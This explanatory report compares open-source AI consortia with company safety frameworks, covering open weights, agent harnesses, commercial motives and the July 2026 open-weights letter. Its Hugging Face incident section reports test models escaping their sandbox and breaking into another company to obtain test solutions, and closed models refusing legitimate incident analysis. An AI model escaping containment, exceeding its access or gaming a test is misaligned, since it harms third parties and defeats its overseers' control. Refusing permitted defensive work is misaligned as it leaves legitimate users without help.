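# Industry consortia for open-source AI: their safety commitments compared with company safety frameworks

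## Open models, industry consortia and company safety frameworks

Since 2023, technology companies have formed several consortia to develop artificial intelligence in the open. A consortium here means a group of separate organisations that pool work or money under a shared name, even if they call it an alliance or a coalition. Some consortia build AI models that anyone can download, and others produce security software or written guidance. Over the same period, developers of the most capable models have published company safety frameworks, which are rules for testing their own models for severe risks and deciding what protection those models need. Companies present both as ways to make AI safer, but consortia and frameworks address partly different dangers and place duties on different people. Company announcements loosely use several of the terms needed to compare them.

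### Model weights and degrees of openness

A language model is a very large calculation that predicts what text should come next. Software turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them through many successive layers to produce the prediction. The numbers it multiplies by are the model's weights, which make up most of its parameters. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, distinguishes the weights from the model's architecture, which is the plan of the calculation. The model cannot produce useful output until training has set the weights, and most of the computing time a developer pays for goes into producing them.

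The chip maker NVIDIA is working on a model with one trillion parameters, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026). At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the model would take up about two terabytes, which fits on one consumer hard drive. Running such a model takes far more expensive hardware than storing it, but copying it is as easy as copying any other large file.

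The developer of a closed model keeps those files on its own servers, and outsiders use the model only through the developer's service. The developer can therefore filter and log requests, suspend users or replace the model at any time. An open-weight model is one whose files the developer publishes. NVIDIA, for example, offers the weights of its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model under a licence on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with a few lines of code to load and run the model on the user's own machine. Users can also train the model further on new data, which is called fine-tuning. This changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour, including its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

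Supporters of open weights accept that releasing them has a drawback. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many large open-source projects, argues for open models in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), but concedes that released weights are "beyond any single developer's control" and that modified versions can be hard to trace. A developer that regrets a release can take down its own download page but cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

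Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires more than open weights. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot share, but must describe it. The Decoder reported that Meta's Llama models, among the best-known downloadable models, did not meet the criteria, although Meta promoted itself as a champion of open AI.

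Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, criticized the Open Source Initiative's definition in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, objecting that a single standard does little to describe the spectrum of openness. He has a point, because a yes-or-no label puts a developer that publishes only weights in the same class as one that also publishes most of its data and methods. Companies use the term more loosely. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, plans to "open source the weights" of its Grok models. Under the definition, weights count as open source only when they come with the training code and information about the data.

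The difference between open-weight and closed models matters more for misuse than the difference between open-weight and open-source models. Someone who wants to train away a model's refusals needs the weights and some examples of the behaviour they want, but not the original training data.

### Agents and harnesses

A model on its own takes in text and produces text, according to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026). It cannot open a file or send an email. An agent is an AI system that can do such things because a program around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions.

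When a programmer asks an agent to repair code that fails a test, the harness sends the model the request and a list of tools it may call. The model produces text that names a tool and a file. The harness detects the tool call, opens the file and puts its contents into the model's next input. The model then produces a correction, which the harness writes into the file before running the test and returning the result to the model. This loop continues until the test passes or the harness reaches a limit. The harness also selects which files and earlier decisions to include in the model's limited input, and saves notes so that work can resume later.

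*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, and gives Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as examples of harnesses. Many protections can be built into the harness, the layer around the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists permissions and sandboxing among the main parts of harness design. A sandbox is a sealed-off environment that keeps an agent's mistakes from affecting other systems. The Linux Foundation argues that the AI safety debate has focused on models and neglected harnesses, and several consortia have made harnesses a large part of their work.

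It is less clear how much a harness can do by itself. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* overstates the harness's role when it holds that the harness, not the model, determines what an agent perceives and how it acts. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* points out that developers now train leading models with particular harnesses in the loop, so each shapes the other, and that abilities that once needed elaborate harnesses tend to move into the model. Open weights further limit what a harness can do, because anyone who downloads a model also chooses its harness, so strict permissions constrain only the people who decide to use them.

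### What each consortium produces

The consortia have similar names and share many members, so it is easiest to tell them apart by what they make.

- The Nemotron Coalition builds models. NVIDIA (2026) announced it on 16 March 2026 with eight AI companies, to develop open models jointly, starting with a base model from NVIDIA and the French developer Mistral AI.
- The Open Secure AI Alliance (the Alliance, for short) gathers open security tools for AI. NVIDIA launched it on 27 July 2026 with partners including Microsoft, Cisco and the security company CrowdStrike, and The Stack reports that it moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September.
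- The Coalition for Secure AI, or CoSAI, writes guidance and works towards common standards. It dates from July 2024 and operates under OASIS Open, an international standards body.
- The AI Alliance does a mixture of things. IBM and Meta started it on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 other organisations, as reported by Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*.

The AI Alliance's launch objectives include benchmarks, a catalogue of vetted safety and security tools, open models in many languages, software for AI chips, training in AI skills, and educational material for policymakers. CoSAI's work has been narrower. Its review of its second year, published in July 2026, lists six publications on subjects such as responding to AI incidents and controlling what agents may access. CoSAI also announced in the review that the AI Alliance had joined its technical steering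 committee. The Nemotron Coalition's models are not yet available. On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA said that the first Nemotron 4 model, built with the coalition's data and expertise, would arrive in early 2027.

The consortia do not all fit neatly into categories based on what they produce. Members of the Alliance contribute models as well as tools, and the Alliance is drafting its own guidance, a scheme for reporting AI incidents. Five of the eight companies that first joined the Nemotron Coalition (LangChain, Mistral, Perplexity, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab) are also on the Alliance's current list of partners.

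CoSAI differs more fundamentally from the other three because it does not promote open models. Cisco's launch announcement lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the founders, and all three keep their leading models closed. OpenAI and Anthropic were absent from the Alliance when it moved to the Linux Foundation. CoSAI publishes its own work under open licences, but its charter contains no position on whether developers should release weights.

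### Company safety frameworks, and security as against safety

A company safety framework covers one developer's own models. It usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model requires extra safeguards. One such threshold would be the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Safeguards are any measures that keep a model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse, filtering its output or limiting who has access. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are well-known examples of company frameworks. Consortia have touched on this subject without making it a focus. CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* lists "responsible scaling policies" among the proposed products of one of its working groups, but none of the six publications in the second-year review has that title.

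Most consortium work is about security, while these frameworks are about safety. Security means protecting systems, including AI systems, from attack. In company frameworks, safety means preventing severe harm from a model's misuse or its own behavior.

The clearest statement of the boundary is in CoSAI's charter. CoSAI (2024) covers model theft, the poisoning of training data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read. It excludes misinformation, bias, "malware generation, phishing content generation" and other matters that it groups under content safety. If an office agent follows instructions hidden in a web page and sends confidential files to a stranger, that is a security failure, which CoSAI's guidance addresses. A model that writes malware at a customer's request has not been attacked, and the charter puts this case outside the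 project. A company could therefore apply all of CoSAI's guidance and still sell a model that helps criminals.

Content safety is only part of safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, has separate sections on assessing dangerous capabilities and on loss of control (the risk that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system), and neither problem requires an attacker.

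Security and safety overlap. A thief who copies a closed model's weights can remove its refusals, so a security failure becomes a safety problem. A sandbox contains an agent whether an outsider has hijacked it or it goes wrong unprompted. CoSAI's own scope includes preventing large-scale abuse, which fits poorly with its exclusion of malware. Security work can do most for safety against cyberattacks, because better-defended targets suffer less when someone misuses a capable model to attack them. The Alliance's case for open tools rests mainly on this point. The argument applies poorly to other dangers that frameworks cover, because a scanner that finds software flaws does not stop a person from using a model to work on a pathogen.

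The difference is clearer with open-weight models. Much of the effort to secure a closed model goes into preventing theft of its weights, which is no longer a concern once the developer publishes them. People can then download the model and misuse it on their own machines, where security measures protect the person misusing it.

### Aims, contributions and commitments

Consortium announcements tend to mix three things that need different kinds of evidence. One is a statement of aims, such as the Alliance's declared mission that defenders everywhere should have advanced open tools "they can trust and control". An outsider can agree or disagree with this mission, but can hardly show that any particular member has failed at it.

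Contributed tools are more tangible. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists dozens of them, including Garak, a free program that checks language models for weaknesses such as data leaks before release. Anyone can download Garak and test whether it works. But publishing it doesn't oblige anyone to run it or act on the results. A long list of contributions is therefore good evidence of engineering effort, but readers can infer little from it about how the contributors treat their own models.

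A commitment specifies who must do what, and when. Little in the launch announcements meets that standard. NVIDIA says in its release that the Nemotron Coalition's members "may contribute" data, research and staff, and that its statements about products are not "a commitment, promise, or legal obligation". Such wording is routine in corporate press releases and reveals little about anyone's intentions, but it means the text cannot be classed as a commitment. SpaceXAI plans to release the Grok weights but gives no date. A company safety framework is closer to a commitment in form because it ties a named developer's decisions to test results, although the developer usually writes the rules, runs the tests and can revise both.

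The consortia's closest thing to a commitment is the Alliance's draft incident-reporting scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), it would require participating companies to disclose certain mishaps with agents and preserve detailed records. It would also set time limits, such as 72 hours for notifying customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Compliance with such a deadline is easier to check than compliance with a mission statement. But SAFE is still a proposal, open for comment since 4 August 2026, and its deadlines bind no one until organisations sign up to a final version. Its sponsors also stress learning over enforcement in The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

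## Why large companies build open AI together

The consortia impose few obligations on their members, yet companies that compete for the same customers keep joining them. Members have stated some of their reasons, and reporters and analysts have inferred others from what the members sell.

### Sharing the cost of a model

NVIDIA gave the cost of training as its reason for starting the Nemotron Coalition. The company's Kari Briski said in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia expands open AI model portfolio and enlists partners for frontier development* (2026) that frontier models, the most capable of their time, take an investment that most organisations cannot make alone. Robin Rombach, who heads the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, gave the smaller companies' view in NVIDIA's launch release, saying that independent partners together can reach the scale they need for the next generation of open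 models.

This explains the smaller members' interest better than NVIDIA's. NVIDIA was training Nemotron models before the coalition existed, and it supplies the computing power for the coalition's joint model through DGX Cloud, its rented computing service. The other members mostly contribute knowledge and data.

| Member | Joined (2026) | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | March | Develops the base model with NVIDIA |
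| Black Forest Labs | March | Skill with images and video |
| Cursor | March | Requirements from real programming work, and test data |
| LangChain | March | A harness for agents, and tests of how well they use tools |
| Perplexity | March | Experience in developing models |
| Reflection AI | March | Work on dependable open systems |
| Sarvam | March | Voice and local languages |
| Thinking Machines Lab | March | Data |
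| Prime Intellect | June | Practice tasks for training agents |
| H Company, NAVER Cloud, Nous Research | June | Data, training tasks, tests and specialist knowledge, announced for the group as a whole |

Mistral and NVIDIA first train a base model, which can continue text but does not yet follow instructions reliably. Post-training then trains it to answer questions or act as an agent, and most of the other members contribute at this stage.

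Prime Intellect contributes reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that a program can score. In a programming environment, for example, a model might try several repairs to faulty code. A script tests each repair, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of steps that led to a pass more likely. The company offers more than 2,500 environments, covering subjects from web browsing to cybersecurity, under licences that let anyone reuse them (Prime Intellect, 2026).

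Prime Intellect also holds that the second stage, post-training, has replaced the first as the hard part of building a frontier open model. If so, the smaller members' contributions matter more than their share of the computing bill would suggest. The company sells post-training as a service, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

### What the Nemotron Coalition has released

The largest model associated with the coalition is Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA released on 4 June 2026. It has 550 billion parameters but uses about a tenth of them for each piece of text, which makes it faster to run. NVIDIA's announcement, reprinted in Channel Post MEA's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Ultra for AI Agents*, credits the coalition with contributions. Those contributions cannot have included the first stage of training, because Briski described that stage as complete on 16 March, the day NVIDIA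 announced the coalition.

NVIDIA published the weights, training data, training recipes and reinforcement learning environments for Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*, which ranks the model among the most open from any developer. This release goes well beyond open weights and towards the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. The article also finds that the model is far faster than its competitors and among the best from a US developer, but not in the top tier for performance.

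NVIDIA followed with smaller releases, adding Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in August and the Super VL and Bolt models in October. Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, credits coalition members with providing data, research and expertise for Nemotron models in general, which makes it hard to tell how much the coalition contributed to any one model.

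The coalition's first project, the base model from Mistral and NVIDIA, is meant to be the basis for the Nemotron 4 family. In August, employees thought the family might be ready by late autumn, according to a report by The Information carried by BNN Bloomberg. NVIDIA has added cybersecurity companies to the coalition, but the first model in the family, Nemotron 4 Super, is not due until early 2027. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge whether joint development produces a better model than NVIDIA would have built alone.

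### Selling what open models run on

NVIDIA earns most of its money from chips, and anyone who downloads a model needs chips to run it. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* infers that NVIDIA gains if open AI spreads, because it sells chips to everyone. Models and chips are economic complements, like printers and ink, so when one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other.

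A company can profit from giving a model away if doing so increases sales of its other products. Suppose a chip maker spends $300 million training a model and publishes it. Two thousand companies run the model, and each buys $1 million worth of its chips to do so. After production costs, the chip maker keeps $1 billion of the $2 billion in revenue, which is $700 million more than it spent on training.

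But some of those customers would otherwise have paid for a closed model, and its developer might have bought just as many chips from the same maker to serve them. Only sales that would not have happened anyway count as a gain. In this example, the chip maker breaks even if 30 percent of the sales are new. A developer that sells only access to its own model has no chip sales to offset the $300 million. These figures are invented, but they show why a chip maker can afford to give away a model when a company such as Anthropic could not.

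Nemotron's technical details fit the inference. The minimum hardware that NVIDIA (2026) lists for Nemotron 3 Ultra is eight of its newer chips or sixteen of its older H100s, and it lists no other company's chips. NVIDIA also did the first stage of training in NVFP4, a compact number format it developed for its Blackwell chips. People can adapt open weights to other hardware, but NVIDIA's is the easiest to use.

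Bryan Catanzaro, NVIDIA's vice president of applied deep learning research, said in an interview quoted by Turing Post that the first purpose of Nemotron is to let NVIDIA continue to exist as a company. NVIDIA could benefit both by selling more chips and by learning, as it trains large models, what its next chips will need to do well.

Cloud companies and service providers have a similar interest. Briski's October post lists CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Nebius and about twenty others as partners that help customers adapt Nemotron. They can charge for computing time or expertise even though the model is free.

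The companies' commercial interest in open models affects their incentives on safety, even if their other reasons for building them are sincere. A company that profits whenever someone runs an open model has less commercial reason to delay a release than one that could keep the same model closed and sell access to it.

### Depending less on closed suppliers

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that NVIDIA and 24 other organisations published in July, says that customers do not want to be locked into one provider or lose what they have built on its models. This gives them a reason to want open models, because a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep using the same version for as long as it likes, even if the developer raises its prices or stops offering the model.

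Cost is part of this motive. SiliconANGLE cites MIT researchers as saying that open models cost 87 percent less to run on average, though they account for only about 20 percent of use. The security company CrowdStrike has built its SafeMind models on Nemotron. *Open Models, Harnesses Key To Making AI-Powered Security 'Sustainable'* (Alspach, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, and NVIDIA's, Jensen Huang, both gave lower costs as one of the aims. Security software can call a model many times a day, so a high price per call adds up.

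Companies openly say they want to avoid depending on a single supplier, which is plausible because buyers in most industries want the same. Nemotron reduces their dependence on model developers more than their dependence on hardware suppliers. A customer that moves from a closed model to Nemotron no longer depends on the model's developer from day to day, but if it follows NVIDIA's recommendations, it will run the model on NVIDIA's chips.

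The companies building open models also don't want closed ones to disappear. Briski's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* quotes Huang telling an audience in March that the choice is not between the two: "It's proprietary and open." Several coalition members sell products that use both kinds. Aravind Srinivas, the head of Perplexity, described a system that passes each task to whichever model suits it. Such a company can use open models both to bargain with closed suppliers and to replace them.

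### The Hugging Face incident

A break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, gave supporters of open models their best example of the risks of depending on closed suppliers. The break-in happened over the weekend of 11 July 2026, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. An AI agent got into part of the company's internal systems and reached some datasets and login credentials. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

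Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI was measuring how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could attack software. It had made them less likely to refuse such work so that the test would show their full ability. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they found a previously unknown flaw in a piece of supporting software and used it to get online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions and broke in to get them.

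When Hugging Face's staff began to analyse the attack, they first tried closed models. This required giving a model large numbers of real attack commands and asking what the commands did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked those requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

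The staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They used it to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and work out the order of events and which credentials the attacker had touched. The company estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, including the credentials in it, inside the company.

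NVIDIA launched the Alliance less than a week after OpenAI's disclosure. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) used the incident to explain why such a group might be needed, and said GLM 5.2 helped repel the attack. Hugging Face says it used the model more narrowly, to work out what had happened after its own monitoring system, which also uses a language model, detected the break-in.

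The incident is good evidence that defenders need a capable model they can run themselves. Hugging Face recommends choosing and checking one before an emergency, which seems sensible whatever one thinks of open release. Approved access to closed models could solve part of the problem. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets approved security teams use its models for defence. If Hugging Face had had a suitable arrangement with Anthropic in July, the closed models might have done the work. But it would still have had to send stolen credentials and attack data to an outside company, which it can avoid by running an open-weight model itself.

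The incident is one case in which open weights helped a defender. It does not show that releasing weights makes the world safer overall, because it does not measure what attackers gain from the same models. Hugging Face itself warns that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The case is not evidence against open models either, since the attack came from closed models whose developer had lowered their safeguards for a test. If anything, it supports the complaint that closed models can fail in ways that harm outsiders.

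### Answering Chinese open models

The model that helped Hugging Face came from China, as did the strongest open-weight model at the time, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Moonshot released it on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the leading American models, which set off the industry's push to defend open weights. BNN Bloomberg also links the attention to open models to rising AI costs and cheap Chinese alternatives.

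NVIDIA tends to describe its motive more diplomatically. When reporters asked about Nemotron 4 in August, Briski replied that "every company and every country" needs open frontier models, without mentioning China. The open letter's signatories come closer to mentioning it when they warn against driving innovation overseas. The evidence that NVIDIA wants to outdo Chinese models in particular therefore comes mainly from news reports, though The Information's sources were working on Nemotron 4.

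NVIDIA also changes its appeal to national interest to suit its audience. At an event in Berlin in October, it presented its open models as a route to European "sovereign intelligence". In Washington in December, it presented many of the same model families as advancing American technology leadership. A model that anyone can download can do both, but the two aims are hard to combine into a single patriotic purpose. The coalition includes three European companies: Mistral, H Company and Black Forest Labs.

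Huang is an unlikely opponent of Chinese AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, notes that Huang has called Chinese open models "excellent". Lichtenberg adds that President Xi Jinping had claimed openness as a Chinese virtue in a Shanghai speech the week before the letter, which makes it awkward for American companies to present open AI as a distinctly American cause.

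### The open-weights letter

The companies say openly that they want to influence regulation. By late July, officials in Washington were debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. On 23 July, nearly 200 start-ups asked the White House not to crack down on open models. "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" made the same request the next day. Its 25 signatories included NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation.

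Their economic argument starts from the history of open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. They say open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, and let businesses save expensive frontier models for the hardest problems. More developers and cloud providers can then compete, which lowers prices and spreads the gains more widely.

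The signatories' security argument is that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. When weights are open, many researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. In their view, relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because outsiders may not be able to detect a fault that affects every user. They admit that developers lose control of released weights, but say prohibition is the wrong response.

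The signatories ask policymakers to give researchers and start-ups more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This defense was pointed because White House adviser Michael Kratsios had that week accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. The signatories distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying and want targeted rules for unlawful copying.

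The number of signatories grew quickly. OpenAI and Google, which were missing from the first version, signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). PPC Land reported 77 signatory organisations in its account of Anthropic's reply on 27 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August, and the page carrying Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gave a total of more than 270 the next day. Amazon and SpaceX had signed by then, but Anthropic had not.

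The late signatures complicate the first press accounts, which described a conflict between open-model and closed-model companies. The Next Web had named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the companies with most to gain from a crackdown on Chinese models, but two of the three then signed a letter opposing one. Signing required little of them. The signatories ask the government for restraint but do not have to release any models themselves, so OpenAI could sign and keep its best models closed. Willison reads the letter as an attempt to discourage the government from limiting open-weight models in the name of safety. If he is right, gathering a long and varied list of signatories was a large part of the letter's purpose.

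### The dispute over the letter

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the most detailed reply in a statement the company published on 27 July. He denied ever having advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He accepted the letter's claims that open weights widen access, increase competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. His objections concern what happens when models become more dangerous.

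One objection to open models is the risk of misuse. Amodei fears that powerful models will help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks, and sees a potentially higher risk from open ones because their developers can neither monitor how people use them nor withdraw them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI withdrew the prototype involved by deactivating and encrypting it, which worked only because the company had never published the weights.

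The signatories answer that defenders gain from the same models. That is plausible for software, where a company can use a model to find a flaw and fix it before an attacker exploits it. Amodei doubts that the balance will always favour defenders. His main example is biology, which the signatories do not address. He argues that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case.

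A related objection is that people can remove an open model's safeguards. The signatories reply that openness lets more people build and improve safeguards. Amodei sees no reason to assume that this makes them easier to develop, and thinks the opposite at least as likely. Both claims may be partly right. Outside researchers can invent better safeguards for an open model, but someone who wants to misuse it does not have to install them. Researchers have to test how well any protection survives in released weights, and Amodei mentions promising research on training methods that might make open models safer.

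Critics have also questioned the motives on both sides. The letter's signatories include companies that sell chips, rent out computing power or build open models, and they would lose business if governments restricted open weights. Amodei has been accused of self-interest too, because restrictions could protect Anthropic from cheaper rivals. He agrees that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his aim. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but adds that limiting access may favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers. These commercial interests are a reason to check each argument carefully, but they don't show which one is right.

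The two sides are closer than the headlines suggested. Both oppose a general ban and want targeted measures against unlawful distillation. Amodei also agrees that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for safety, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to misuse them.

They differ most over when the government should step in. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. (Alignment means how far a model behaves as its developers intend.) Waiting for demonstrated harm is more defensible for a closed model, because its developer can still change it or shut it down. By the time an open-weight model is shown to cause harm, thousands of people may already have downloaded it.

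Amodei acknowledges that an American rule requiring tests before release would not reach a developer that publishes its weights from another country, so he says the tests would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI.

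## Who runs the consortia and what members must do

Amodei wants governments to require tests for every sufficiently capable model. A consortium can bind only the organisations that join it, and only if joining means agreeing to some rules. The four groups differ a good deal in who makes decisions, but none appears to tell members how to test or release their own models.

| Group | Host or legal form | Who decides | Size |
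|---|---|---|---|
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Linux Foundation project since September 2026 | Not stated on its home page | 122 names on NVIDIA's list in late October 2026 |
| CoSAI | Open project of the standards body OASIS Open | A governing board and a technical steering committee | More than 40 partners when Meta joined |
| AI Alliance | Several legal entities, including a US trade association | A board for each entity, which leaves daily project decisions to others | 200 member organisations |
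| Nemotron Coalition | Joint development project | NVIDIA leads | 12 companies by June 2026, and some cybersecurity companies since |

### How the Open Secure AI Alliance began

When NVIDIA launched the Alliance on 27 July 2026, it published a mission, a list of partners and some examples of their tools. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* calls the group "a movement" and invites other organisations to express interest in joining. The post doesn't include a charter or schedule, name a board, or specify who would settle disagreements between members.

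The Linux Foundation was a partner from the first day. It described its role in its usual terms, as a neutral home where competitors can work on infrastructure they all need. NVIDIA also said the Alliance would build on two of the foundation's existing efforts. One is the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which develops security tools and good practice for open-source software. The other is Akrites, a month-old scheme for repairing flaws in the open-source programs that banks, hospitals and power grids depend on.

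Press reports disagree about how many organisations founded the Alliance. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* counts NVIDIA and more than 35 partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (2026) reports nearly 40 companies, and Chen (2026), in *Nvidia leads new Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared cybersecurity defenses*, reports more than 40. The Linux Foundation's launch-day post lists 37 organisations, including the foundation itself. One of them is NVIDIA, so the list has 36 partners, which is consistent with StorageReview's figure. But StorageReview names nine organisations that are not on the foundation's list, including Mistral, GitHub and Uber, which brings the combined total to 46.

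The most likely explanation is that companies were still joining while reporters were writing, so each count was roughly right at the time. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) later gave a figure of "roughly two dozen" founders, which is harder to explain because both launch lists are much longer.

NVIDIA kept adding names to its launch post. By late October the post listed 122 organisations as "inaugural partners", including Amazon, which joined on 4 August, so readers can't identify the founders from the current page. The total counts some subsidiaries separately from their owners, such as Red Hat (owned by IBM) and GitHub (owned by Microsoft).

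Most of the growth happened within days. On 4 August, eight days after the launch, NVIDIA put the membership at more than 120 and named Amazon and Visa among the newcomers. Large companies rarely agree to burdensome contracts in a week, so the speed suggests that joining required little more than permission to use the company's name. The list came with no public record of when each member joined. SiliconANGLE named the investment company BlackRock as a member in August, but BlackRock is not among the 122. Either the report was mistaken or BlackRock left without an announcement.

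### The move to the Linux Foundation

The Linux Foundation took over the Alliance on 2 September and issued a formal press release on 14 September (Linux Foundation, 2026). Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* explains that NVIDIA stepped back so that a single vendor would not steer the group. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) notes that the move formalised a role the foundation had already begun to play, and that NVIDIA remains a member and a co-author of SAFE, the Alliance's main proposal.

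Organisations now apply to join through the foundation's online enrolment system. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, invites companies, researchers and government partners to contribute tools, models or research, work with bodies such as OpenSSF on shared standards, and help shape guidance for policymakers. It sets no minimum for any of these.

At the time of the move, the home page listed no charter, board, technical committee or membership fee. The Alliance may still have a charter, because Linux Foundation projects normally adopt one. It is also unclear whether all 122 organisations on NVIDIA's list have since enrolled with the foundation or some have only agreed to let NVIDIA name them.

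### What Linux Foundation hosting settles

Under similar arrangements with its other projects, the foundation normally holds the project's trademark, so the company that started the project cannot take the name back or stop a rival from using it properly. The Alliance's website already carries the foundation's copyright notice and links to its trademark policy. The foundation's staff also usually handle enrolment, invoices and contracts, so competitors do not have to trust one of their own with the money.

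Many Linux Foundation projects use the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement about where contributed code comes from. Programmers add a line with their name to each change they submit, certifying that they wrote the code or have the right to pass it on under the project's licence. Companies can then build on one another's work with less fear that somebody will later claim to own part of it.

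Companies join a consortium by signing a contract, which is mostly about money. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an older Linux Foundation group that works on protecting data while a chip is processing it, is a typical case. The Linux Foundation's *The Confidential Computing Consortium Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement* sets up a fund for technical projects, with a charter that the group's governing board can amend. To join, an authorised representative of the company signs the agreement and emails it to the foundation, which confirms that the company is eligible, countersigns and sends an invoice. By signing, the company takes on an "irrevocable, binding obligation" to pay and to meet the agreement's other terms (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2025).

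Membership fees can be large. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), another Linux Foundation body, charges $370,000 for each of its eight platinum places, or $350,000 for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Its silver fee ranges from $10,000 for companies with fewer than 100 employees to $95,000 for those with 5,000 or more, and Linux Foundation members get a discount on that too. Non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free if AAIF approves them, but they can't vote. The Alliance may charge far less, or nothing.

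Such fees mainly buy members influence over budgets and priorities. The technical work is often open to non-members too. *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023), for example, lets anyone take part in OpenSSF's technical projects. An unpaid volunteer can therefore write much of a tool's code, and a member can pay its fees without contributing any.

None of these arrangements applies to a member's own models. The trademark policy covers the Alliance's name, and contribution rules cover code that people submit to its projects. If Mistral trains a model and publishes the weights itself, it does not need the Linux Foundation's approval, and the foundation has no say in which dangers Mistral tests for before publishing.

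A charter could require more of members. Companies that join the Linux Foundation's *Financial Services Open Source AI Fund* accept the obligations in its charter and must also comply with policies that the board adopts later. If the Alliance ever made the SAFE draft a condition of membership, it could use a similar clause to make members report incidents. But large members usually hold seats on the boards that would have to adopt such a policy, and a company that disliked the policy could leave.

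### Who has stayed out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent at the launch, and none of them was on NVIDIA's list in late October. Google has an indirect link through Wiz, a cloud security company it agreed to buy in 2025, which is a member under its own name. Meta is also absent, although the launch coverage focused on the other three. Its absence is in some ways more surprising, because it helped found the AI Alliance and signed the July letter in favour of open weights.

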